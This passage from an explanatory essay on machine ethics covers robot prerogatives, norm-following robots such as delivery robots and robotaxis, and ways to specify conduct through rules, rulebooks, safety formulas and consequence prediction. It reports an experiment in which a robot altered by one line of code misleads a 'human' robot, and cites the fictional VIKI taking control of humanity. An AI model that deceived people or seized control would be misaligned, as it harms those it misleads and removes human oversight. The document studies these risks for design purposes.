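Francis and Karhu prefer to answer by limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override. They also consider whether the earlier decision might give the nurse permission to leave the robot alone, as a fair lottery can. Suppose ten people could each have 10 units of some benefit, or eight could have 12 each and two could have 5 each. If a lottery decides who gets what in the unequal division, each person can expect an average of 10.6 units. Once the lottery is held, it seems right to respect the result,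 even though an equal division might have been best without one.

Because of this limit, their argument applies to few cases in practice. Staff can stop most hospital machines, and a robot that nobody can stop is dangerous for other reasons.

### What a machine lacks

A good person is allowed to give her own life and plans more weight than a stranger's. Philosophers call this permission a prerogative. In a 2023 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Linda Eggert gives the example of someone who could save five strangers only by sacrificing her own life. That person may generally choose not to save them.

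Designers can demand more self-sacrifice from a robot than anybody could demand of a person, because a robot has no life to lose. If a bookcase is falling towards a child, a babysitter may be entitled to stay out of its way, but a robot should get between them if that will help. The owner may lose a $20,000 machine, which is a real cost but matters far less than a babysitter's life.

A robot also has no friends or children of its own to favour. It can still put its owner first in some matters, because that is its job, just as a nurse looks after her own patients before those on another ward. This partiality comes from the owner's claims and the maker's promises to her, and it has limits. Eggert leaves open whether a car may protect its passenger at other people's expense, as the passenger might protect herself, given that governments have to value all citizens' lives equally.

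Copying a human moral code into a machine may also copy the freedom it gives people to pursue their own ends. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent" that permits agents to pursue personal ends even when another action would do more good. This rule is sensible for people, who need time for their own lives, but a care robot has no personal ends that could excuse it from fetching a glass of water.

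In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, Grau (2010) argues that a standard complaint about utilitarianism, the theory that people should always maximise overall happiness, need not apply to robots. The complaint is that utilitarianism asks people to give up the projects and attachments that make their lives their own. Grau points out that designers can build robots without such projects. He also suggests that it might be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then make it set that life aside for the general good.

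But another complaint about utilitarianism is that it allows some people to be sacrificed for the good of others. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI takes control of humanity to save it from itself, and accepts that some people will be harmed. Grau points out that violating someone's rights is just as bad when a robot does it. A designer may therefore make a robot give up more of its own safety than a person would have to, but the robot's lack of a self is no reason to let it sacrifice people.

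Eggert describes how forgetting this could mislead designers. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If it is wrong only because of what it would show about the person who pushed him, a robot could apparently push him without doing anything wrong. She suggests starting instead from the victim's rights, which do not depend on who pushes him.

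She also notes that people have excuses that machines lack. Soldiers often act under duress or with poor information, so we may partly excuse them for killing innocent people. Eggert concludes that the rules for robot weapons must be much stricter than those for soldiers. The engineers who write those rules are not under such duress. But this is not a counterexample to the Reduction to Acts Thesis, because excusing an act is different from permitting it. A frightened soldier who shoots a civilian has still done something wrong, so the thesis does not imply that anyone may program a robot to do the same.

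### Agency without duties

Eggert uses the phrase "agency without duties" for a machine that acts independently but owes nobody anything. This raises a puzzle when such a machine injures someone, because philosophers usually suppose that violating a person's rights means failing in a duty to that person. If a car has no duties, it seems unable to violate a pedestrian's rights by running her over.

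Eggert thinks that calling the injury bad luck, like a shark attack, takes the pedestrian's rights too lightly. Thomson held that even something that isn't a moral agent can violate a right. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't, because neither can be subject to a moral constraint. The simplest answer is that the people who built or deployed the car wronged the pedestrian, and this seems enough where somebody was careless. Eggert worries about harms that nobody can trace to a human failing, as in Matthias's responsibility gap. The victims of such harms may have suffered an accident rather than a wrong.

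Designers could also make a robot behave as though it had duties, which is close to what Kuipers proposes. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because the robot would not recognise moral considerations as moral or care about getting them right. She thinks people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to those who can want to do the right thing, and she compares doing otherwise to appointing psychopaths as judges. She accepts that this matters much more in a criminal court than at a recycling plant. Most of what a robotaxi does seems closer to work at a recycling plant, but Eggert worries most about decisions to harm people, which a car may occasionally have to make.

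### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply a similar argument to robot weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They think there would be a serious moral objection to using a robot weapon even if it chose its targets as well as a good soldier would, because it couldn't act for the right reasons, or for any reasons at all. They compare the robot to a sociopathic soldier who does what he should but isn't moved by moral considerations. If they are right, the thesis also fails in the other direction, since it could be wrong to give a machine a task that a person may do.

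Two of the three later acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that a robot unable to act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would be a reason to replace them with robots. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the original argument as unsound. Even Purves and his colleagues think greater benefits could outweigh their objection, for instance if robots made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

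This objection is weak against most civilian robots. A pedestrian at a crossing needs the car to stop and loses nothing if it stops without respecting her, just as the child in Kant's shop depends on the shopkeeper's conduct and not his motive.

Skerker and colleagues raise a different objection that applies only to war. They think soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can understand the value of a human life. So a soldier can't pass on his permission to kill to a machine that doesn't understand that value. Pedestrians haven't given up this right to drivers, so drivers have no such permission to pass on.

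### The good person as a default

These counterexamples don't give designers a reason to ignore what good people do. In most ordinary situations, nobody will change their behaviour because of the robot's programming, it is clear who will benefit, and the right choice doesn't depend on the agent's own interests. A robot that finds a wallet should return it, and one that sees a wet floor should warn people. The thesis gives the right answer in cases like these, and a designer who wants to depart from it should be able to name the difference between robot and person that justifies it.

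Francis and Karhu also consider a replacement, the Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. Under this thesis, people may program a machine to act in a certain way if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations would be permitted to acquire a disposition to act that way. Francis and Karhu are not sure the thesis is true. A disposition to torture llamas might be bad for a person to have even if she never met a llama, but an instruction to torture llamas might not matter in a machine that never used it.

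Asking what rule a good person would choose for all the robots is a better practical test than imagining what a good person would do on a single occasion. Suppose a woman walking past a house sees someone collapsed on the floor inside. She may well be right to break the glass in the door. But suppose a company programs its 10,000 delivery robots to do the same, and each passes 200 houses a day. If they mistake something else for a collapsed person at one house in a million, they will break into about two homes a day by mistake, and burglars may learn to fool them into opening more. The company would do better to have its robots call an ambulance and stay by the door.

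## Is following social norms the same as behaving well?

Kuipers thinks a company that writes one rule for thousands of robots should take it from the norms of the society where the robots work, because norms keep people trustworthy enough to cooperate. But that doesn't show that every norm is worth following, or that a robot that follows them all treats everyone decently.

### What a robot has to know about a norm

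In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, a type of action in a given context. Enough members of a community must follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Most customers in a coffee shop queue and most put milk in their coffee, but only queuing is a norm, because nobody demands that others take milk. Norm competence is the ability to represent, learn and apply norms.

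Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as a list of five things:

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*<sub>f</sub>, *P*⟩

*S* is the community, *C* the context and *A* the action. *D*<sub>f</sub> is how strongly people demand the action, from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictly required), and *P* is how widely they comply. For queueing, *S* might be the people of Leeds, *C* a shop where others are waiting and *A* joining the back of the line. *D*<sub>f</sub> could then be 0.8 and *P* 0.95.

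Norms depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked either what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or not allowed to do (prohibitions). They kept the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 came up for only one place, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that has learned how to behave in a library has therefore learned little about how to behave in a restaurant, and it also has to recognise which of the two it is in.

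Malle, Bello and Scheutz list four kinds of evidence from which a robot could learn norms: explicit instructions, what people do, how their actions burden them or benefit others, and what people approve or disapprove of. All four have gaps. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, and a robot that only watches can't tell which of these is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everybody would rather be served at once. Prohibitions are harder to learn, because people who obey them usually do nothing that a robot could observe. Disapproval reveals a prohibition only after somebody has broken it, and nobody wants a robot to find out by trial and error what upsets people. Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend giving the robot a starting set of norms, which it then updates from teaching, observation and feedback.

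When norms conflict, the robot has to compare their strengths. An algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz is designed to make a robot obey as many norms as possible and to minimise its total violations, weighted by how strong each norm is and how long it is violated. For example, a hospital robot might cross to the wrong side of a corridor for two seconds to let a patient's bed through.

But *D*<sub>f</sub> measures how strongly people demand something, not how good their reasons are. If the members of a club care intensely about dress and hardly at all about how they speak to the waiters, a perfectly norm-competent robot will weigh each as the members do.

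### Norms or values?

Engineers often describe their aim as "value alignment", which means making a machine's behaviour consistent with human values. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Matthias Scheutz says he prefers "norm alignment". He says machines don't have values, and that norms are more a way for a society to regulate behaviour than a matter of individual assessment. If he held an open umbrella during a meeting, he wouldn't violate anyone's values, but he would clearly break a norm.

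The umbrella example shows what value alignment can miss, since a robot could share a room with people for years without threatening anyone's values and still be unbearable. But a machine can serve people's values without having its own, and people need values to decide which norms to give up. Scheutz himself would start a robot with the law and broad principles, such as not killing or stealing, before having it learn local norms.

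### Seven troubles with norm-following robots

Critics have identified seven problems with robots that follow social norms. The most obvious is bias, which arises when designers mistake their own group's norms for everyone's. For example, a reception robot that asks every visitor to remove their hat may insult a Sikh wearing a turban, even though its designers only meant it to be polite.

Another problem is paternalism. Designers may pick norms they think are good for people and build a robot that holds its users to them. For example, a household robot that ignores any command containing a swear word makes its owner give commands without swearing, even at home.

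Letting users choose the norms avoids this but can produce a tyranny of the majority. Suppose four in five residents of a block of flats vote to have the robot at the door question young men in hoods. The young men who live there would be stopped every evening, even though they had a vote too.

People's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what they want. In pluralistic ignorance, people follow a norm they privately dislike because each thinks the others support it. An office robot that sees everyone staying until seven may infer that they should, and start booking meetings for half past six. Each worker then takes the bookings as more evidence that the others like long hours.

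People sometimes follow a norm they know is bad because changing takes effort, a problem known as the path of least resistance. For example, staff who believe in equality may still suggest a male voice for a robot that assigns work and a female voice for one that brings coffee.

Norms also go out of date. A greeting robot that held out its hand in April 2020 would have been following a norm that much of Europe had just abandoned. Constantly updating the robot's norms doesn't fully solve this, because the robot can't tell whether the first person to wear jeans to the office is starting a trend or merely breaking the dress code.

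Finally, robots can change norms. People who spend all day giving curt orders to a voice assistant may begin to speak to one another the same way.

Paternalism and majority tyranny are mainly problems when robots *enforce* norms. A robot restricts people if it punishes them for swearing, but not if it only avoids swearing itself. Designers can avoid much of the problem by having robots follow more norms than they enforce.

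### How far the replies reach

A defender of norm-following can say that a robot should follow local norms only when they don't violate the law or basic rights. The robot at the door then couldn't stop residents because of how they look, even if a majority voted for it. This limit prevents the worst results of bias and majority rule, but it doesn't help with the office robots' voices, which probably break no law. The limit has to include basic rights because laws can also be unjust, as racial segregation laws were.

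Designers can also separate what people do from what they endorse. The office's managers could ask staff anonymously whether they want late meetings and whether they think their colleagues do. If most don't want them but think their colleagues do, the managers have found pluralistic ignorance, and the robot should stop booking the meetings. But this method can't expose a bad norm that people sincerely like.

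A third reply is that people can contest and revise norms. Kuipers describes how people explain and justify their actions to one another, which spreads a new moral view until, eventually, the consensus of a whole society changes quickly. If people can challenge a robot's norms as easily as each other's, outdated ones needn't last. This works only if complaints reach someone with the power to change the robot before everyone has got used to how it behaves.

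The defender can add that anyone who understands a norm knows when to break it. A double line may be illegal to cross, but a sensible driver will cross it to get round a stopped delivery truck when the way is clear. Waymo's cars now do this too, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The same article includes a second-hand report of a Waymo that slowed down at an intersection without fully stopping. Going round the truck serves one purpose of traffic rules, which is to keep traffic moving, while rolling through a stop only saves a moment. Allowing exceptions is therefore useful only with some test of which ones are justified.

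### A car among speeding drivers

Suppose a driverless car is on a city street with a limit of 30 miles an hour, and everyone else is doing 40. According to Streetsblog California's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), drivers know the police are unlikely to ticket them unless they exceed the limit by more than 10 miles an hour, so they treat 10 over the limit as the normal speed and get angry with anyone who drives more slowly. If most drivers do this and demand it of each other, it meets the definition of a norm, and a car that learned only by watching them would speed too.

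Waymo's policy is to follow the posted speed limit, though its cars may go slightly over it in some situations, such as changing lanes. According to Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*, videos show Tesla's robotaxis going five or more miles an hour over the limit. People involved in Tesla's launch argue that this is safer because it doesn't disturb the flow of traffic.

That argument is strongest on freeways. Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's Highway Launch* describes a car going 65 mph in 75 to 80 mph traffic as a rolling obstacle that forces other cars to brake and change lanes. But Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo has paused these rides in every US market, so for now the question arises on streets where people walk and cycle.

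Braking distance grows with the square of speed, which is a reason to keep to the speed limit there. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and about 23 metres from 40. If a child steps out just far enough ahead for the slower car to stop in time, the faster car, braking equally hard from the same point, hits her at about 26 miles an hour (√(40² − 30²)).

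The car should therefore keep to 30. Drivers behind it would lose a little time, but speeding would put the child at risk. The "community" that demands 40 consists of drivers, so she had no say in the norm. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the appropriate speed depends on the road and the weather and isn't always the posted limit, so in heavy rain the car may need to go slower than 30.

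The norm may also be weaker than drivers think. According to Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025), between 33 and 49% of human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco were speeding, depending on the type of road, so most were obeying the limit. Campolettano (2025) used more than a million observations that the company's cars made in free-flowing traffic. Waymo estimates that full compliance in the two cities would prevent 82 deaths a year. If that is roughly right, a fleet that made driving at the limit seem normal would change the norm for the better.

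### A delivery robot on a crowded pavement

A car can fall back on the speed limit, but right-of-way law doesn't settle how a robot should give way to pedestrians. Moe and Andrews point out in *Make Room for Robots* that this law assumes everyone using the street is a person or has a person in control.

People are already forming habits around robots. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours doing fieldwork on delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robots kept going. If a person was in the way, the robot sounded a horn or played a polite recorded request to let it pass. It steered silently round dogs, signs and boxes. One robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but quietly went round a barking dog. Cheon and Shin call the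 expectation that people will yield "robot privilege".

A robot that learned its norms by watching this street could easily conclude, wrongly, that people ought to make way for robots because nearly everyone does. The robots' own horns helped to produce that behaviour, and it doesn't show that pedestrians demand it of one another. People were also unsure how to treat the robots. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), Cheon and Shin describe pedestrians fiddling with the robots' antennas and opening their food compartments.

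The delivery robot maker Starship says its machines are safe and that perceptions need to change, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. But some people cannot step aside for a robot, even if perceptions do change. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, part of a campaign against legalising the machines, gives the examples of a wheelchair user with no dropped kerb nearby and a blind person whose guide dog has learned not to lead her into the road. The University of Pittsburgh banned delivery robots after a student could not reach the only dropped kerb, according to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*.

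When there is no norm to copy, a designer can start from what is at stake for each side. A delivery company loses only a little time if its robot waits, but a wheelchair user may lose her only safe route if the robot doesn't give way, so the robot should yield. It must do more than stop, because a robot that halts in the middle of a narrow pavement still blocks it. Moe and Andrews report that draft international standards would have robots stand aside and keep a "shy distance" from people. Coral Gables, Florida, has ordered robots always to yield, limited them to 11 kilometres an hour and forbidden them to stand on the pavement for more than 30 minutes except for a pickup or delivery, according to Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026).

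Any such rule is partly a guess, so cities need to be able to change it. Glendale, California, approved a one-year trial in which two companies may each run 30 robots, and the city can cancel the agreements with 30 days' notice, Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. Chicago's trial will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

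An alderman in one Chicago ward blocked the expansion of delivery robots after an online survey drew about 500 responses, nearly 83% of them strongly opposed, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. Such a survey probably attracts people who are already annoyed and may miss housebound residents who would welcome deliveries. But it let residents object before people across the ward got into the habit of stepping aside for robots.

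### Whose norms apply?

Kuipers leaves open what robots should do when norms differ between societies. The natural answer is that a robot should follow local norms, as a British driver keeps to the right in France. The people around the robot can then predict what it will do.

*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) proposes grouping norms into "institutions", which describe a social situation and attach obligations, prohibitions and permissions to the roles in it. A robot built for one set of norms would be usable in few settings. With norms attached to roles, a delivery robot could move from Seoul to Miami and keep the same role while taking on different obligations.

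A "place" can be much smaller than a country, though. In one of the Seoul districts, office workers hurried along looking at their phones and nearly collided with the knee-high robots, while people in the other strolled and stopped to watch the robots. So a robot speed that is considerate in one district might be a nuisance in the other.

Different levels of government can also set different rules for the same pavement. Florida gives delivery robots rights similar to a pedestrian's and doesn't let cities ban them, but Coral Gables requires them to yield to pedestrians. A robot can comply with both by yielding. Where one law requires what another forbids, the company has to keep the robot out of the area until officials or courts settle the conflict.

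Local norms are a bad guide when following them wrongs somebody. Suppose shopkeepers in a town serve men before women, and most customers expect it. A shop robot there should still serve people in the order they arrive, even though some will find it rude, because equal treatment is a basic right.

Critics may object that a foreign manufacturer is imposing its own culture. That objection would be fair for greetings or how close to stand, which local people should decide, but it is much weaker when the robot is protecting a customer from being treated as less important than the man behind her.

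## How can good conduct be specified for a machine?

A shop robot should serve people in the order they arrive, but engineers can't build a machine from that rule alone. They also have to decide whether a customer who steps away to fetch milk keeps her place, and how the robot can tell whether someone is queuing. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to build to and test against. Engineers can write one as rules with exceptions, a ranking of rules or a numerical limit. They can also have the robot predict the results of its actions, learn from past cases or follow a document in plain English.

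### Rules with exceptions

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), Townsend, Paterson and colleagues describe how engineers can work with ethicists, lawyers and users to turn broad principles into rules for a particular robot. They call these SLEEC rules, because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed.

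The team first chooses the principles that matter for this job, including autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. A machine can't act on a word like "autonomy", so the team chooses something practical to represent it, such as the user's consent or her instructions. The team then lists what the robot can do and considers how each ability might affect each principle. This robot can recognise speech and work the curtains, so one early rule is that it should open the curtains when the user tells it to.

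That rule respects her autonomy, but she may be half dressed and in full view of the street. Townsend and colleagues would keep the rule and extend it to protect her privacy. The team could add "unless the user is undressed", for instance, but would then have to decide what the robot should do if she insists.

Engineers write the finished rules in a small formal language built from the words "when", "then", "within" and "unless". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give three rules for a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of them reads:

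`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

A name that begins with a capital letter is an event, such as the arrival of meal time. A name that begins with a small letter is something the robot can check when it needs to, such as whether the user is busy. In ordinary words, the three rules are:

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
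| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is occupied, in which case it reminds her later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

R2 and R3 conflict, although each rule looks sensible by itself. If the user slips at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone, R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm then goes off at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so no robot can obey both rules. Software can find conflicts like this before anyone builds the robot, by translating the rules into mathematics and searching for sequences of events that make them incompatible.

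When Calinescu and colleagues describe how to implement the rules, they let the smoke alarm override the ban in R3. This is a better solution than the one-minute ban they also suggest, which would let the robot meet R2's deadline. Under that ban, if the alarm went off ten seconds after the fall, the robot would still have to wait 50 seconds while the user lay in a smoky kitchen, which no human carer would do.

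R3 has a worse fault. It treats silence as refusal, so it stops the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, who needs it most. Applying the ban only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent fixes this. It also gives the engineers more work, because the robot must be able to ask whether she is okay and recognise whether she has answered.

Adjusting a time limit or a condition won't resolve every conflict between rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one rule that requires a robot to notify a caregiver and another that blocks the notification to protect the user's privacy. Somebody has to decide which matters more. Townsend and colleagues don't give the principles a fixed ranking, since the answer may depend on whether the notification is about a missed snack or a suspected stroke.

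The main advantage of these rules is that a nurse or a user can read them and object. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) also puts them in a precise logical form that standard reasoning software can handle, but adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

The main weakness of SLEEC rules is that they cover only what somebody thought of. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody could write out every exception, and that a rule containing them all would be too long to use. More exceptions also wouldn't fill every gap. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules determine how a system responds to particular conditions, not what its overall objectives are. For example, the care robot in *Robot & Frank* could obey R1, R2 and R3 while planning a burglary.

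Some robots may turn out to have no workable set of rules, because the people involved can't agree or the robot can't detect what the rules depend on. Calinescu and colleagues would then cancel the project, and they count that as a good result.

### Ranking the rules

Engineers have to specify which rules take priority over others before a car can cross a solid line for a good reason. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. The method uses a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority among them.

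Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the car complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse. A rule about speed might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A rule about hitting people might measure the energy a collision transfers to their bodies. Scores are more useful than a yes or no when the car can't avoid breaking a rule. If the car is certain to hit someone, braking can't stop it from breaking a rule against hitting people, but it can lower the energy score, so the score favors slowing down as much as possible.

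The car chooses between two outcomes by comparing their scores on the highest-ranked rule. It uses the next rule only if those scores are equal, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose a parked van partly blocks the lane, and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the van? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
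| *a*: carry straight on | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| *c*: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| *d*: cross the line and swing wider | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the van has the highest priority and a short path the lowest, so *a* is the worst choice and *c* is better than *d*. The choice between *b* and *c* depends on the two rules in the middle. If keeping clear of obstacles ranks above staying in the lane, the car takes *c*. If the order is reversed, it takes *b*. The engineers can also leave those two rules unranked, in which case the rulebook allows either path.

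Censi and colleagues consider this freedom a strength, because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. They argue that engineers shouldn't choose the priorities for safety and liability, which should come from national or global regulations after public discussion. The same applies to some choices that look like details. If the van in the example were a cyclist, the order of the two middle rules would determine how much room the cyclist gets.

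A strict ranking can also give silly results, because the higher rule takes priority however small its violation would be. A car that ranks lane-keeping above clearance would pass within a hand's breadth of the cyclist to avoid putting one tyre on the line. Engineers can give two rules equal rank and add their scores, but they then have to decide how many centimetres of clearance are worth a second over the line.

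The ranking matters even more when a crash is unavoidable. In one test, Censi and colleagues gave a car's planning software false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (about 21 miles an hour), and the team had limited its braking, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the software chose to swerve into the opposite lane, because the extra distance would let the car hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the software chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

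The second choice is defensible, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But a manufacturer also has a financial interest in not being at fault, and a strict ranking of this kind would make the car accept a deadly crash in its own lane to avoid causing a scratch in the next one. That is a good reason not to let manufacturers make the decision.

In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of the road in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. Adding a rule is awkward because only one placed at the bottom of the priority order is sure to preserve the earlier rankings of outcomes. A safety rule that engineers discover late belongs near the top, where it may reverse choices they had already settled.

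### Numerical limits

Some norms involve quantities that people usually leave vague. For example, drivers learn to keep "a safe distance" from the car in front. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaces such phrases with formulas. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

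They don't require a car never to be in a crash, because a car with others on every side can't stop them from driving into it. It must only never cause a crash, and must avoid one if it can do so without causing another. The model starts from five pieces of common sense, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. "Do not hit someone from behind" becomes a minimum distance, *d*, between two cars travelling in the same direction:

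*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The values in this table are illustrative because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumptions about response times, acceleration and braking.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (about 45 mph) |
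| *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| *a* | The most the rear car might accelerate before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>min</sub> | The least the rear car will brake after it responds | 5 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>max</sub> | The most the front car is expected to brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car covers 10 metres in its response time at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 21 metres per second and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The front car travels 25 metres while it brakes, so the rear car must start at least 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres behind. With a response time of one second, as a slower human driver might have, the distance would be 44.4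 metres.

A car that follows this rule will never run into the car in front if the assumptions hold. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the rear car could hit it at about 16 miles an hour. Regulators could guard against this by assuming harder braking, but cars would then have to leave a larger gap. If the front car might stop dead, as though it had hit a wall, the rear car would need to stay more than 54 metres back. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size, forcing the car to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the model to be useful as well as safe, and they accept that an overly defensive car confuses people and blocks traffic.

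Formulas are valuable because engineers can prove things about them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for cars following one another and for cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both share responsibility for avoiding a crash. But formulas suit only norms that depend on measurable quantities. Distance and speed are easy to put into an equation, but it is hard to see what to measure when deciding whether to let a flustered learner driver out of a side road.

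### Predicting the consequences

Engineers can have a robot predict the results of its possible actions and choose the best one, instead of listing what it should do. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes how Winfield and his colleagues tried this with small robots. One robot had the position of a virtual hole in the floor, while a second, standing in for a human, headed straight for the hole without detecting it. If the "human" would be equally safe whatever the first robot did, the first robot protected itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that would leave the "human" safest.

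The robot saved the "human" every time by driving into its path, which made the "human" turn away. The team then added a second "human" heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. There was time to save at least one, but the robot sometimes set off towards one, detected the other and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either. Winfield had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one. Even choosing one at random and sticking to that choice would probably have saved more of them.

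In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built a more elaborate version with two humanoid robots, one of which again played the human. The arena contained two small tables, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the helper robot used the direction of the "human's" gaze to infer which table the "human" was walking to. The helper then simulated going to up to five places itself and scored each result.

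The scores followed the order of Asimov's laws, with the "human's" safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Safety scores ran from 0 to 1 and depended on the distance from the dangerous table. The robot took account of orders and its own safety only if the "human's" predicted safety score was above 0.75, which meant the "human" would stay more than about 36 centimetres from the table. The robot changed course only when the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which made it less likely to switch back and forth.

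| Situation | What the helper robot did |
|---|---|
| It was heading for the dangerous table, and the "human" stood still | Went to the safe table |
| The "human" ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The "human" walked towards the dangerous table | Blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger |
| The "human" ordered it to the safe table, then walked towards the dangerous one | Blocked the way first, then carried out the order |

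Vanderelst and Winfield show five trials of each experiment, in which the helper robot did what they intended. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the task was very easy. The researchers told the helper where the danger was, and overhead cameras tracked both robots. The robot standing in for the human moved in a straight line at no more than about three centimetres a second, and stopped whenever the helper came within half a metre. A toddler heading for a staircase is much faster and may go round the robot.

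The robot that the same researchers made competitive or aggressive with a tiny change to its code also worked this way. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes two robots, a helper and one standing in for a human, that play a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The floor has two buttons, and only one earns a reward. Only the helper knows which one. It can go to either button, point to either button or do nothing, and it predicts the outcome of each action.

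Let *q*<sub>h</sub> measure how good the predicted result is for the "human" and *q*<sub>r</sub> how good it is for the robot. The line they changed determined which of these numbers the robot maximized.

| The robot maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| *q*<sub>h</sub> | Points to the right button if the "human" is heading for the wrong one, and otherwise leaves it alone |
| *q*<sub>r</sub> | Goes to the right button itself, whatever the "human" does |
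| −*q*<sub>h</sub> | Points to the wrong button if the "human" is heading for the right one, and otherwise does nothing |

For each version of the robot, Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs in which the "human" starts towards the right button and three in which it starts towards the wrong one. The aggressive robot could mislead the "human" because its model included the assumption that people go where a robot points. Real people may well do this too, as the volunteers in the smoke-filled building did. A robot that predicts people better can do them more good, but it could also do them more harm if it were made aggressive in this way.

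That doesn't make predicting consequences worse than the other methods, because someone could also delete the word "not" from a SLEEC rule or reverse the priority of the rules in a rulebook. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that laws will have to deal with the people responsible.

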